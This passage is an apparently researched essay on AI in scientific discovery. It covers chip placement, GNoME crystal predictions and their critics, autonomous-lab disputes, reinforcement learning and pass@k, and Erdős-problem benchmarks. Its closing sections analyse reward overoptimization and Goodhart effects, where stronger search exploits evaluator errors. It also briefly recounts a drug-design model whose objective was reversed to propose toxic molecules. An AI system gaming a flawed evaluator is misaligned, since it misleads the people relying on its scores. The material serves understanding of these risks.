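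On BlackParrot, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours, simulated annealing 900 and the commercial program fewer than 3. These figures make AlphaChip look very inefficient as an algorithm. For a chip company, though, the final measurements matter far more than the computing bill. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues give, AlphaChip's run would cost about $2,100, which is trivial next to months of engineers' salaries, and a company would gladly pay that for a better layout.

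The company can't determine which chip layout is better from proxy cost alone, just as a programmer can't determine how fast a program runs by counting its multiplications. AlphaChip's layout for BlackParrot had a much better proxy cost than the human expert's but did worse on every final measure in the table.

A full test on a modern public chip design could settle more of the argument, but neither side has been able to offer one. Google keeps its TPU blocks confidential, and the one 7-nanometre design it has released lacks information that the commercial software needs to evaluate timing and power. The San Diego team's other 7-nanometre designs use an academic imitation of a factory process. Goldie and colleagues also complain that they asked more than ten times for the exact 45-nanometre circuit files from the first study and did not get them.

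## Materials and molecules, where the score leaves out what people value

An engineer who distrusts AlphaChip's proxy can run the commercial software and get better figures in three days. People searching for new crystals have no equivalent software. A computer can estimate whether a crystal would be stable, but only laboratory work can show whether anyone can make it, and finding a use for it may take much longer.

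### How GNoME searched for crystals

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration), a Google DeepMind system, searches for arrangements that would hold together. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Take a known crystal and replace some or all of the atoms of one element with another element. This produced more than a billion candidates.
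2. Estimate each candidate's energy with ten neural networks, and drop those that look clearly unstable.
3. Calculate the energy of the survivors with density functional theory (DFT), a much slower method based on quantum mechanics.
4. Retrain the networks on the results, and add the stable crystals to the stock that supplies the next candidates.

After six rounds, the share of checked candidates that were stable rose from less than 6 percent to more than 80 percent. A second version of the search started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms for each promising formula. Its success rate rose from under 3 percent to 33 percent.

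### Computed stability

A compound with a low energy can still be unstable, because its atoms might have an even lower energy as a mixture of other compounds. GNoME's objective is therefore a difference:

$$\Delta E = E_{\text{candidate}} - E_{\text{hull}}$$

Here $E_{\text{hull}}$ is the lowest energy the same atoms could have as any mixture of the other known crystals. These lowest energies, plotted against composition, form a surface called the convex hull. A candidate below the hull counts as stable.

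Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom relative to the pure elements. A candidate A₃B competes with a mixture of AB and leftover A. Half the atoms in that mixture belong to AB, so its energy is −0.5. If A₃B has an energy of −0.55, it lies 50 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom below the hull and counts as a discovery. Then someone finds A₂B, with an energy of −0.8. A mixture of A₂B and leftover A has three-quarters of its atoms in A₂B, so its energy is −0.6. That is lower than A₃B's energy, so A₃B no longer counts as stable.

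This is why GNoME has two headline figures. The larger one comes from comparing its crystals with earlier databases, and the smaller one from also comparing them with each other.

| What Merchant and colleagues counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Structures below the old hull | 2.2 million |
| New structures on the updated hull | 381,000 |
| Structures that match crystals other people made independently | 736 |

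People had previously known of about 48,000 crystals that were stable by the same calculations, so Merchant and colleagues claimed "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". The 736 matches are good evidence that the list contains real compounds, but we can't tell from them what share of it is real, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

DFT is an approximation, so the search might favour crystals whose energies DFT underestimates. Merchant and colleagues tested this with a more accurate version of the calculation. Of the predicted crystals with two or three elements, 16 percent were no longer stable, compared with 10 percent for the Materials Project, an older public database. The difference is small and may have causes other than the search.

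### What two chemists found in the list

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three of new, useful, and plausible to make.

Their main objection is that DFT treats a crystal as if it were at absolute zero, with each element in its own fixed positions. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although the two have the same charge and nearly the same size. The two elements would almost certainly mix at random at the temperatures used to make such compounds, giving the same structure as the known compound La₂SeO₂.

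A standard formula shows how strong this effect is. When two elements mix at random in equal amounts, the free energy falls by

$$k_B T \ln 2$$

for each position they share, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this is 76 meV. In TbSmSeO₂, two atoms in five take part, which makes about 30 meV per atom. The ordered crystal would need an energy advantage larger than that to win, and two such similar elements are unlikely to provide it.

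Treating similar elements as if they occupied separate positions in a crystal also inflates the count. For the main search, GNoME made substitutions only if the resulting formula was missing from two large databases. One of its entries, TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, has twelve rare-earth atoms for every four cobalt atoms. If the rare earths mix, it belongs to a family of compounds with three rare-earth atoms per cobalt atom, and chemists already know the members for most of these elements. But there are 55 ways to divide twelve positions among three elements, and 455 ways to choose three elements from the fifteen that Cheetham and Seshadri call chemically very similar. One known structure could therefore yield about 25,000 "new" formulas, though not all of them would pass the stability test.

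Separating similar atoms lowers a crystal's symmetry, so Cheetham and Seshadri could look for the problem across the whole list. The list's four most common symmetry types lack a centre of symmetry, and together they cover about a third of the entries. In the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it covers about 1 percent of the entries. This is stronger evidence of the problem than a few odd formulas, which any list of this size would contain.

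They also picked ten entries at random and traced all ten to known structures, usually with higher symmetry. With a sample this small, up to about 26 percent of the entries, or 100,000, could still lack known structures at 95 percent confidence. A new formula with a known structure can also be a new compound. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the more than 45,500 new structure types that Merchant and colleagues counted with automatic comparison software, which may have counted artificially ordered versions of known structures as new.

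Other entries are impractical for simpler reasons. Nearly 42,000, more than a tenth of the list, contain radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium and plutonium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, but actinium's scarcity doesn't affect the computed energy. TbSmF₃₀ has so much fluorine that its predicted structure contains whole fluorine molecules. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that DFT's difficulty with gases makes such crystals look more stable than they are. If so, the search found an error in its evaluator, much as AlphaEvolve did with badly estimated integrals.

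Cheetham and Seshadri still consider the approach sound and expect the list to contain some novel compounds. Merchant and colleagues had already listed disorder, atomic vibrations and whether anyone can make the crystals as open problems. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether it is fair to call a list of calculations "stable materials known to humanity".

### The A-Lab and its correction

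The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, tries to make predicted compounds. Robots mix powders, heat them, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Programs choose recipes by analogy with published ones and interpret the X-ray pattern. If the target makes up less than half of the product, the laboratory tries another recipe. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) originally reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the team cross-checked them against a Google DeepMind database.

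Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the published patterns and concluded that none of the products was new. In two-thirds of the claimed successes, the A-Lab had probably made a known disordered compound instead of the predicted ordered one.

In Mg₃NiO₄, for example, the predicted ordering of magnesium and nickel would produce an extra peak near 21 degrees in the X-ray pattern, but there is none. The size of the repeating unit also suggests an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. Its edge is 4.214 ångströms long in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a three-to-one mixture should measure about 4.203, which matches the A-Lab's product. Five other products were probably lead-antimony compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s.

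The A-Lab's programs tested whether the target material could explain the X-ray pattern. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must also show that known materials can't explain the pattern equally well. Sometimes even better software couldn't settle this from X-rays alone. Tin and antimony, for example, scatter X-rays almost identically, so the ordered and disordered versions of a compound containing both can produce nearly the same pattern.

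The A-Lab team responded with a manual re-analysis, which *Nature* sent to reviewers. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, confirm 36 of 40 reported successes and call the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data. They write that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials".

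The correction withdraws the claim of novelty but doesn't refute Leeman and colleagues on disorder. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces the target or a partly disordered version of it. The A-Lab may therefore have made 36 of its 57 targets without discovering any new compounds, which would still be an achievement in automation. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that studies state whether they report a design, a material someone has made, a measured property or a confirmed claim. Following that recommendation would have prevented much of this argument.

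### A route to the crystal

The A-Lab's failures show why stability isn't enough. Only 30 percent of its 353 recipes produced their targets. A target's computed stability is the same for every recipe, but the recipe affects how much of the target forms. For one calcium iron phosphate, the first ingredients formed intermediate compounds that left a driving force of only 8 meV per atom for the final step. Another recipe formed a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 percent.

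Slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 failures, and errors in the calculated energies probably caused three more. An error in one compound's energy can make a competing compound wrongly appear stable. This happened with one target because DFT gave its competitor, LaMnO₃, far too high an energy. Chemists make LaMnO₃ routinely, yet the calculation puts it 120 meV per atom above the hull.

Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear connection between computed stability and success among their targets, which were all predicted to be stable or nearly so. Computed stability may still help to discard hopeless candidates, but in this test it didn't help to choose among the rest. *The Future of Material Scientists in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that chemistry has no counterpart to the Schrödinger equation for predicting whether a compound can be synthesised. Automated laboratories could gather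 the missing evidence by trial and error, but *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) describes combining them with generative models at scale as an open challenge.

### How many predictions work

In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues published a stricter test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds by melting the ingredients together. The predictions came from three public databases that use the same method as GNoME to assess stability, but not from GNoME's own list.

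Eight targets formed a predicted structure or a close variant. Nobody had reported three of these compounds before: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Ten targets formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, though X-rays could not rule out the predicted order in three of them. Most of the remaining samples separated into other compounds.

Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. For two of them, the values differed by about 100 meV per atom, four times the typical margin of the compounds that formed.

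Di Gianluca and colleagues also review earlier tests by groups led by Gautier, Narayan and Prein. The results vary enormously, partly because the groups counted different things:

| Test | Targets | Made | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 | includes partly disordered versions |
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | ordered structures at unreported compositions |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | sulfides and selenides |
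| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | six already reported, by their own account |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | three new compounds |

Gautier's group searched one family of compounds that chemists understand well, and calculated the competing energies themselves. The products they obtained in pure form lay at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, a far larger margin than most in the Florida experiment by Di Gianluca and colleagues. Stability seems to be a much better guide when the margin is large and people carefully choose which compounds to search.

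Simple filters may help too. In the Florida test, 11 targets lay below the hull of one database, had a low predicted chance of disorder, and were stable against small vibrations. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers derived this rule from the same 34 compounds, so it needs a test on new ones.

### Why nobody can simply score "new" and "useful"

A program needs a complete list of what people already know to score novelty, and no such list exists. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to exclude known compounds, but a later literature search showed that three of their eight successes were already known. One was in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, although the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical". The generative model MatterGen proposed a material that chemists had already made in a disordered form in 1971.

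The program would also need a rule for how much two materials must differ to count as distinct. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can mix in any proportion. Leeman and colleagues point out that whether a mixture with 10 percent potassium is a different material from one with 20 percent depends on who is asking. Few people would care about the difference in salt, but a tiny amount of another element in the silicon of a computer chip greatly changes how well it conducts electricity.

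Usefulness is even harder to assess. Cheetham and Seshadri argue that a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful, so by their definition GNoME found no materials. Merchant and colleagues screened their list for uses and picked out 528 promising lithium-ion conductors for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri reply that the examples contain elements such as tellurium or iodine, whose compounds let lithium move easily but tend to break down in a working battery. Oxides and fluorides withstand the voltage better but usually conduct poorly.

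A search could combine conductivity and durability in a weighted score, as AlphaChip did with wire length and crowding, but it would need a quick and reliable estimate of each property. The finished material's behaviour also depends on its impurities, defects and grain structure, which a calculation on a perfect crystal omits.

### When someone chooses a harmful objective

A search that proposes useless crystals wastes time, but one whose score measures exactly what a malicious user wants can do harm. Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that a drug-design program that normally penalised toxicity proposed toxic molecules when they rewarded toxicity instead. They did this to warn other researchers and did not make any of the molecules.

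The program did what its altered objective required, so this was not specification gaming. A search procedure works the same way when the sign of the score is reversed, so the danger depends on who can set it. A more accurate evaluator would not have prevented the problem, because better predictions of toxicity make the ordinary search safer but also make the reversed one more dangerous.

Urbina and colleagues suggested that developers offer sensitive models through a controlled interface instead of releasing them, and that researchers have a place to report suspected misuse. A provider that runs the model itself can prevent users from changing the safety terms in the objective and can refuse some requests. These protections are lost once a user has a private copy and can edit the score.

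Other safeguards therefore apply when a design is made into a physical substance. In 2024, for example, a group of scientists who design proteins with AI pledged to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for hazards. Screening doesn't depend on which program produced the design or what its objective was, but a buyer can avoid it by finding a supplier that doesn't screen.

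## Whether the discoveries go beyond what humans already knew

The ten GNoME entries that Cheetham and Seshadri picked at random all had known structures, while AlphaGo Zero found Go sequences that nobody had played before. GNoME's main search started from known crystals, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from only the rules of Go. The two cases differ in too many other ways to prove much, but some leading researchers believe that this difference in starting point determines how far an AI system can go beyond what humans already know.

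### The claim that human data sets a limit

David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, hold the strongest form of this view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system trained to imitate people can become competent at many things but probably not superhuman at many of the most important ones. They think the human data that can still improve a strong system is running out. Human data also can't include a theorem that nobody has thought of.

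Their alternative is experience, the data a system produces by acting and observing what happens. This data improves along with the system, because a stronger player produces stronger games. They also want rewards based on measured consequences, such as a material's tensile strength, with users guiding which measurements count. If an expert judges each idea in advance, the system can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates, as most Go teachers would have underrated move 37.

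Silver and Sutton's example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more. This is weaker support than it looks, because AlphaProof had human proofs to learn from and the Olympiad problems that made it famous already had solutions. AlphaGo Zero is better evidence, but it learned in a simulator with an exact reward. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier systems of this kind never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones.

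Learning from experience is also limited by how quickly the world responds. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, while the A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days. A simulator would be faster than a laboratory, but Sutton doubts that any simulator can be good enough. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes his "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that never stop learning from their own experience.

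Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London on the same idea. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his aim of a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported that it chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computers. By September it had also hired three of Silver's former colleagues from AlphaStar, which beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II. These reports credit Ineffable with no discovery, and its funding, which reflects investors' opinion of Silver's record,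 is little evidence of whether his approach works outside games.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Most of the current systems in this debate are language models that first learn to imitate human text and are then trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If Silver and Sutton are right, this second stage should teach the models to do things they could not do before.

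Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after the second stage. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, then over $M$ problems

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

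Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solves the easier one in 10 percent of attempts and the harder one in 2 percent. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem ($k$) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

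The trained model does far better with a single attempt, but the base model does better with 14 or more because it still occasionally solves the harder problem.

Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed this way on all their mathematical benchmarks. On the Minerva benchmark, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model led the trained version by about 9 percent at 128 attempts. On another test, a trained model started nearly 30 percent ahead but eventually fell behind.

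Lucky guesses can't explain much of the base models' success. A model with enough attempts will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On one benchmark, the base model had given at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder benchmark, the figures were five of six and four of six.

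They concluded that reinforcement learning made good answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, whereas training a model to imitate a stronger one did add some. This poses a problem for Silver and Sutton, because in this case imitation expanded what a model could do more than trial and error did.

The result matters a great deal for search systems because they can make thousands of attempts and, with a reliable evaluator, need only one to succeed. A search may therefore do better with a model that is usually wrong but gives more varied answers, whereas someone who asks a chatbot one question wants a high pass@1.

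But the base model's ability to produce the answers doesn't show that it already knew them. Random typing would also produce them with enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so they kept to realistic numbers such as 128 or 1,024. Even 1,000 attempts can include an answer that wasn't already known. AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in ten thousand. If that estimate was right, 1,000 moves sampled from a perfect imitation of human players would include it about one time in ten, yet nobody would say that Go players already knew the move. Similarly, if a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, something still has to check the attempts to find the one that succeeded.

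Training might also fail to reach new solutions because successful attempts are too rare to learn from. The usual algorithm makes several attempts at a problem and reinforces the ones that did better than the rest. If each attempt has a one in ten thousand chance of success and the algorithm makes 16, all 16 fail more than 99.8 percent of the time, leaving no better attempt to reinforce. Easier versions of the problem can get the learning started, and AlphaProof used its variants this way.

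Several groups have since claimed that better training does let models solve problems their base models can't. Nvidia researchers replied in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which trains for longer on a wider range of tasks. They reported success even on problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it got. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. Yue and colleagues had already called for longer training and for tasks with many steps. Their result is best read as a finding about the training methods of early 2025, applied to models much smaller than today's best.

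### Training on a single problem

Yue and colleagues measured how many different problems a model can solve. A researcher with one open problem doesn't care if the model gets worse at the others. *TTT-Discover*, the system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), therefore runs reinforcement learning on the one problem it is trying to solve.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which is the wrong target when only the best candidate counts. TTT-Discover uses an entropic objective instead. In its standard form, this is

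$$J_\beta = \frac1\beta \log \mathbb E\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is a candidate's score and $\mathbb E$ is the average over candidates. When $\beta$ is close to zero, $J_\beta$ is close to the ordinary average. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the best score that the model can reach.

A consistent model might always score 0.5, while an erratic one scores 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.1, so ordinary training favors the consistent model. With $\beta=10$, the values are 0.5 and 0.77, which favors the erratic model. That is the right choice for discovery because the erratic model has a 65 percent chance of at least one perfect score in ten attempts, while the consistent model has no chance.

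TTT-Discover chooses which earlier solution to build on by a version of the rule that AlphaGo Zero uses to choose moves in its search. With the same language model and amount of computing, it did significantly better than ThetaEvolve, which also trains its model during the search but with more conventional objectives and evolutionary rules.

On the autocorrelation problem, TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's bound, but the agent-directed systems CORAL and AgentDiscover then found slightly lower bounds. Training on the problem is therefore a good way to get better solutions from a given model, but these results don't show that it reaches solutions other methods can't.

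### A test on unsolved problems

A benchmark needs problems without known answers to show whether a system goes beyond human knowledge. Announcements of solved open problems can also show this, but they leave out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that these announcements usually don't say how many problems a company tried, how much it spent, or how much its mathematicians helped.

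Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 conjectures in advance from its 652 open problems. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The list includes the question about convex polygons on which AlphaEvolve had failed.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Each model got one attempt per conjecture to submit a complete Lean proof or disproof, with no human help or internet access and with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The full Astra run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

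Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Question | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of $n$ whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of $2^n$? | no | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if its finite parts are as close as we like to needing only two? | no | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
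| 126 | Take all sums of two different numbers from a set of $n$. Does the number of primes dividing them grow faster than $\log n$? | yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does every network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | When a network must avoid some two-colourable pattern, can its maximum number of links grow like any power $n^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ a fraction from 1 up to 2? | yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

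Pass@k is relevant again here because Astra solved some problems on only some of its attempts. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time, but 548 and 571 only once in three attempts. If the true chance of solving a problem is one in three, all three attempts will fail 30 percent of the time, so Astra could probably have solved a few others with more attempts. But it couldn't have solved most of them this way. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures without a success, and the total bill passed $220,000.

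The requirement for a Lean proof probably lowers the scores. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among $n$ points can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. A model could find a proof like that but run out of money before formalising it.

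Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released that month. An unreleased model produced these manuscripts outside the benchmark's rules, so the 17 is not comparable to Astra's score of two. But the low scores of September clearly no longer describe the best available system. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. That suggests a success rate of very roughly one in ten, on problems that OpenAI selected itself.

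### Three meanings of "beyond humans"

People who disagree about whether AI goes beyond humans often mean different things by "beyond." A system might do what experts could do, only faster. It might combine known ideas in a way that experts had missed. Or it might introduce a new concept that changes how people think about other problems.

There is little doubt that AI speeds up mathematical work. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao accepted that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less by itself. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that he was most interested in how quickly people could now write and revise a mathematical paper. He also warned that a problem can stay open for 50 years because nobody has seriously tried it. At that time, AI tools succeeded on only one or two percent of Erdős problems, mostly easy ones, according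 to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial research contribution.

In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues judged AlphaEvolve on their 67 problems. They thought it excelled at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but that people had missed because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so much time.

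Astra's proof for problem 548 shows how much that description can cover. A tree is a connected network without loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a network of $n$ points with more than $(k-2)n/2$ links contains every tree with $k$ points, if $n$ is at least $k$. The case $k=3$ is easy because the only such tree is a path of two links, and in a network with more than $n/2$ links, some point must have at least two links. For larger $k$, mathematicians had proved only special cases and weaker versions.

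Astra's proof lists the $n$ points in every possible order and, for each order, counts the points linked to the first one. In a network with $m$ links, these counts add up to $2m(n-1)!$. The main step of the proof shows that if any tree with $k$ points is missing, the total is at most $(k-2)\,n!$. So

$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n!, \quad\text{which gives}\quad m \le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}.$$

A network with more links than this must therefore contain every such tree. Counting one thing in two ways is among the oldest tools in this part of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". In hindsight, specialists could have found this argument, but they had worked on the conjecture for decades without doing so. The same may be true of problem 126, for which Astra found three different elementary proofs.

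It is much harder to say whether any system has produced a new concept. If a new concept is one that people can use elsewhere, somebody has to understand it first. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts can take a long time to tell a significant idea from a repackaged one. Bloom understood the solution to problem 1 by recasting it in terms of lattices, regular grids of points, which he found more natural. He considers the proof for problem 571 the hardest of the five and says it will take time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

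The benchmark also doesn't measure the ability to ask good questions, because people posed every problem in it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". A system may well invent useful intermediate statements while proving a result, but a score for solved problems doesn't distinguish that from skilled use of known ones.

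The results of 2026 don't overturn Georgiev and colleagues' judgement of AlphaEvolve, which searches for good constructions and doesn't try to prove general theorems, but they make it look too modest as a judgement of AI in general. Bloom had long criticised the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark, because many of those that AI solved were obscure. Yet he and Adamczewski call the solutions to three famous ones, including the unit distance problem, "a watershed moment". One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims to lower the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25, a huge improvement after years of tiny ones. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that another, a partial result towards the Riemann Hypothesis, would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. These reactions came within days and mostly concern the results' importance and difficulty. An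 important and difficult proof can still rest on known ideas, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof rests on the strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

These successes also count against the strong claim that human data sets the limit. The models were first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, yet they solved problems that no human had solved. Silver and Sutton could reply that reinforcement learning, which OpenAI also uses to train its models, was decisive. Testing this would require comparing the October model with its own base model on the same open problems, with the same number of attempts, which nobody outside the company can do.

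## Why a stronger search makes a flawed objective worse

With a reliable checker such as Lean, extra attempts can only help. But a flawed evaluator gives some bad candidates high scores. A longer search finds more of these candidates, so a system that keeps only the top scorer is likely to keep one whose score is too high.

### Keeping the best of n

Suppose each candidate has a true value $X$ and the evaluator adds an error $Z$, so only the score $U = X + Z$ is available to the system. Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system generates $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

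Variances of independent quantities add up, so the score has variance 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt2$. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected winning score is $\sqrt2\,m_n$. True value and error have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, so on average each supplies half of it:

$$\mathbb E[X_{\text{winner}}] = \mathbb E[Z_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt2}.$$

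| Candidates | Winning score | Winner's true value | Winner's error | Best true value among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The error averages zero across all candidates, but the winner among a million has an error of 3.44. Its true value is also 3.44, so the longer search was still worthwhile, though the result is only half as good as it looked.

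Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general version. If both means are zero and the variances are $\sigma^2$ for true value and $\tau^2$ for error, then

$$\mathbb E[X \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the winner among a million candidates scores 15.4 on average, but only a tenth of that, about 1.5, is true value.

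Measuring the winner again helps when the timer is noisy, but not when the evaluator makes the same error every time, as AlphaChip's proxy does.

### When a few errors are enormous

In the table, true value keeps rising with $n$ because the errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 also triggers a bug that adds 100 points to its score, whatever its true value. With 100 candidates, usually none triggers the bug, and the winner's average true value is about 1.6. With 1,000, usually at least one does, and the average drops to about 1.0. With a million, about 1,000 candidates trigger the bug, and the highest-scoring of them is usually fairly good, so the average recovers to about 2.3.

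The recovery happens only because every bug adds the same 100 points. If errors instead exceeded 10 once in 100 candidates, 100 once in 10,000, and 1,000 once in a million, the largest error among a million candidates would typically be around 1,200, with the next largest hundreds of points behind. The best true value would still be only about 5, so it would almost never affect which candidate wins, and the winner would be no better on average than a candidate picked at random.

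A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score nearly always comes from a huge error. If value and error are instead independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to consist of 5 points of value and 5 of error than of 10 points of error alone.

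*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem about a search that accepts any candidate scoring above a threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than true value has, the average true value of the accepted candidates falls back to the population average as the threshold rises. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted candidates grows without limit. Keeping the best of $n$ candidates should give similar results, since increasing $n$ works like raising the threshold.

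So the shape of the error distribution can matter more than the typical size of an error. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, neural networks trained to predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers. The scores looked light-tailed, and even a deliberate search for high-scoring strings of text found only small rewards. Evaluators of computer code can make much larger errors, such as the score of 200 million in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' tests.

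Both theorems assume that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. If the evaluator makes its largest errors on especially bad candidates, a longer search can do worse than picking at random.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of this effect in language models. Developers often train these models by asking people which of two answers is better, fitting a reward model to the replies, and then optimising against the reward model. Asking people at every stage of the optimisation would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and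 scored them with the gold model.

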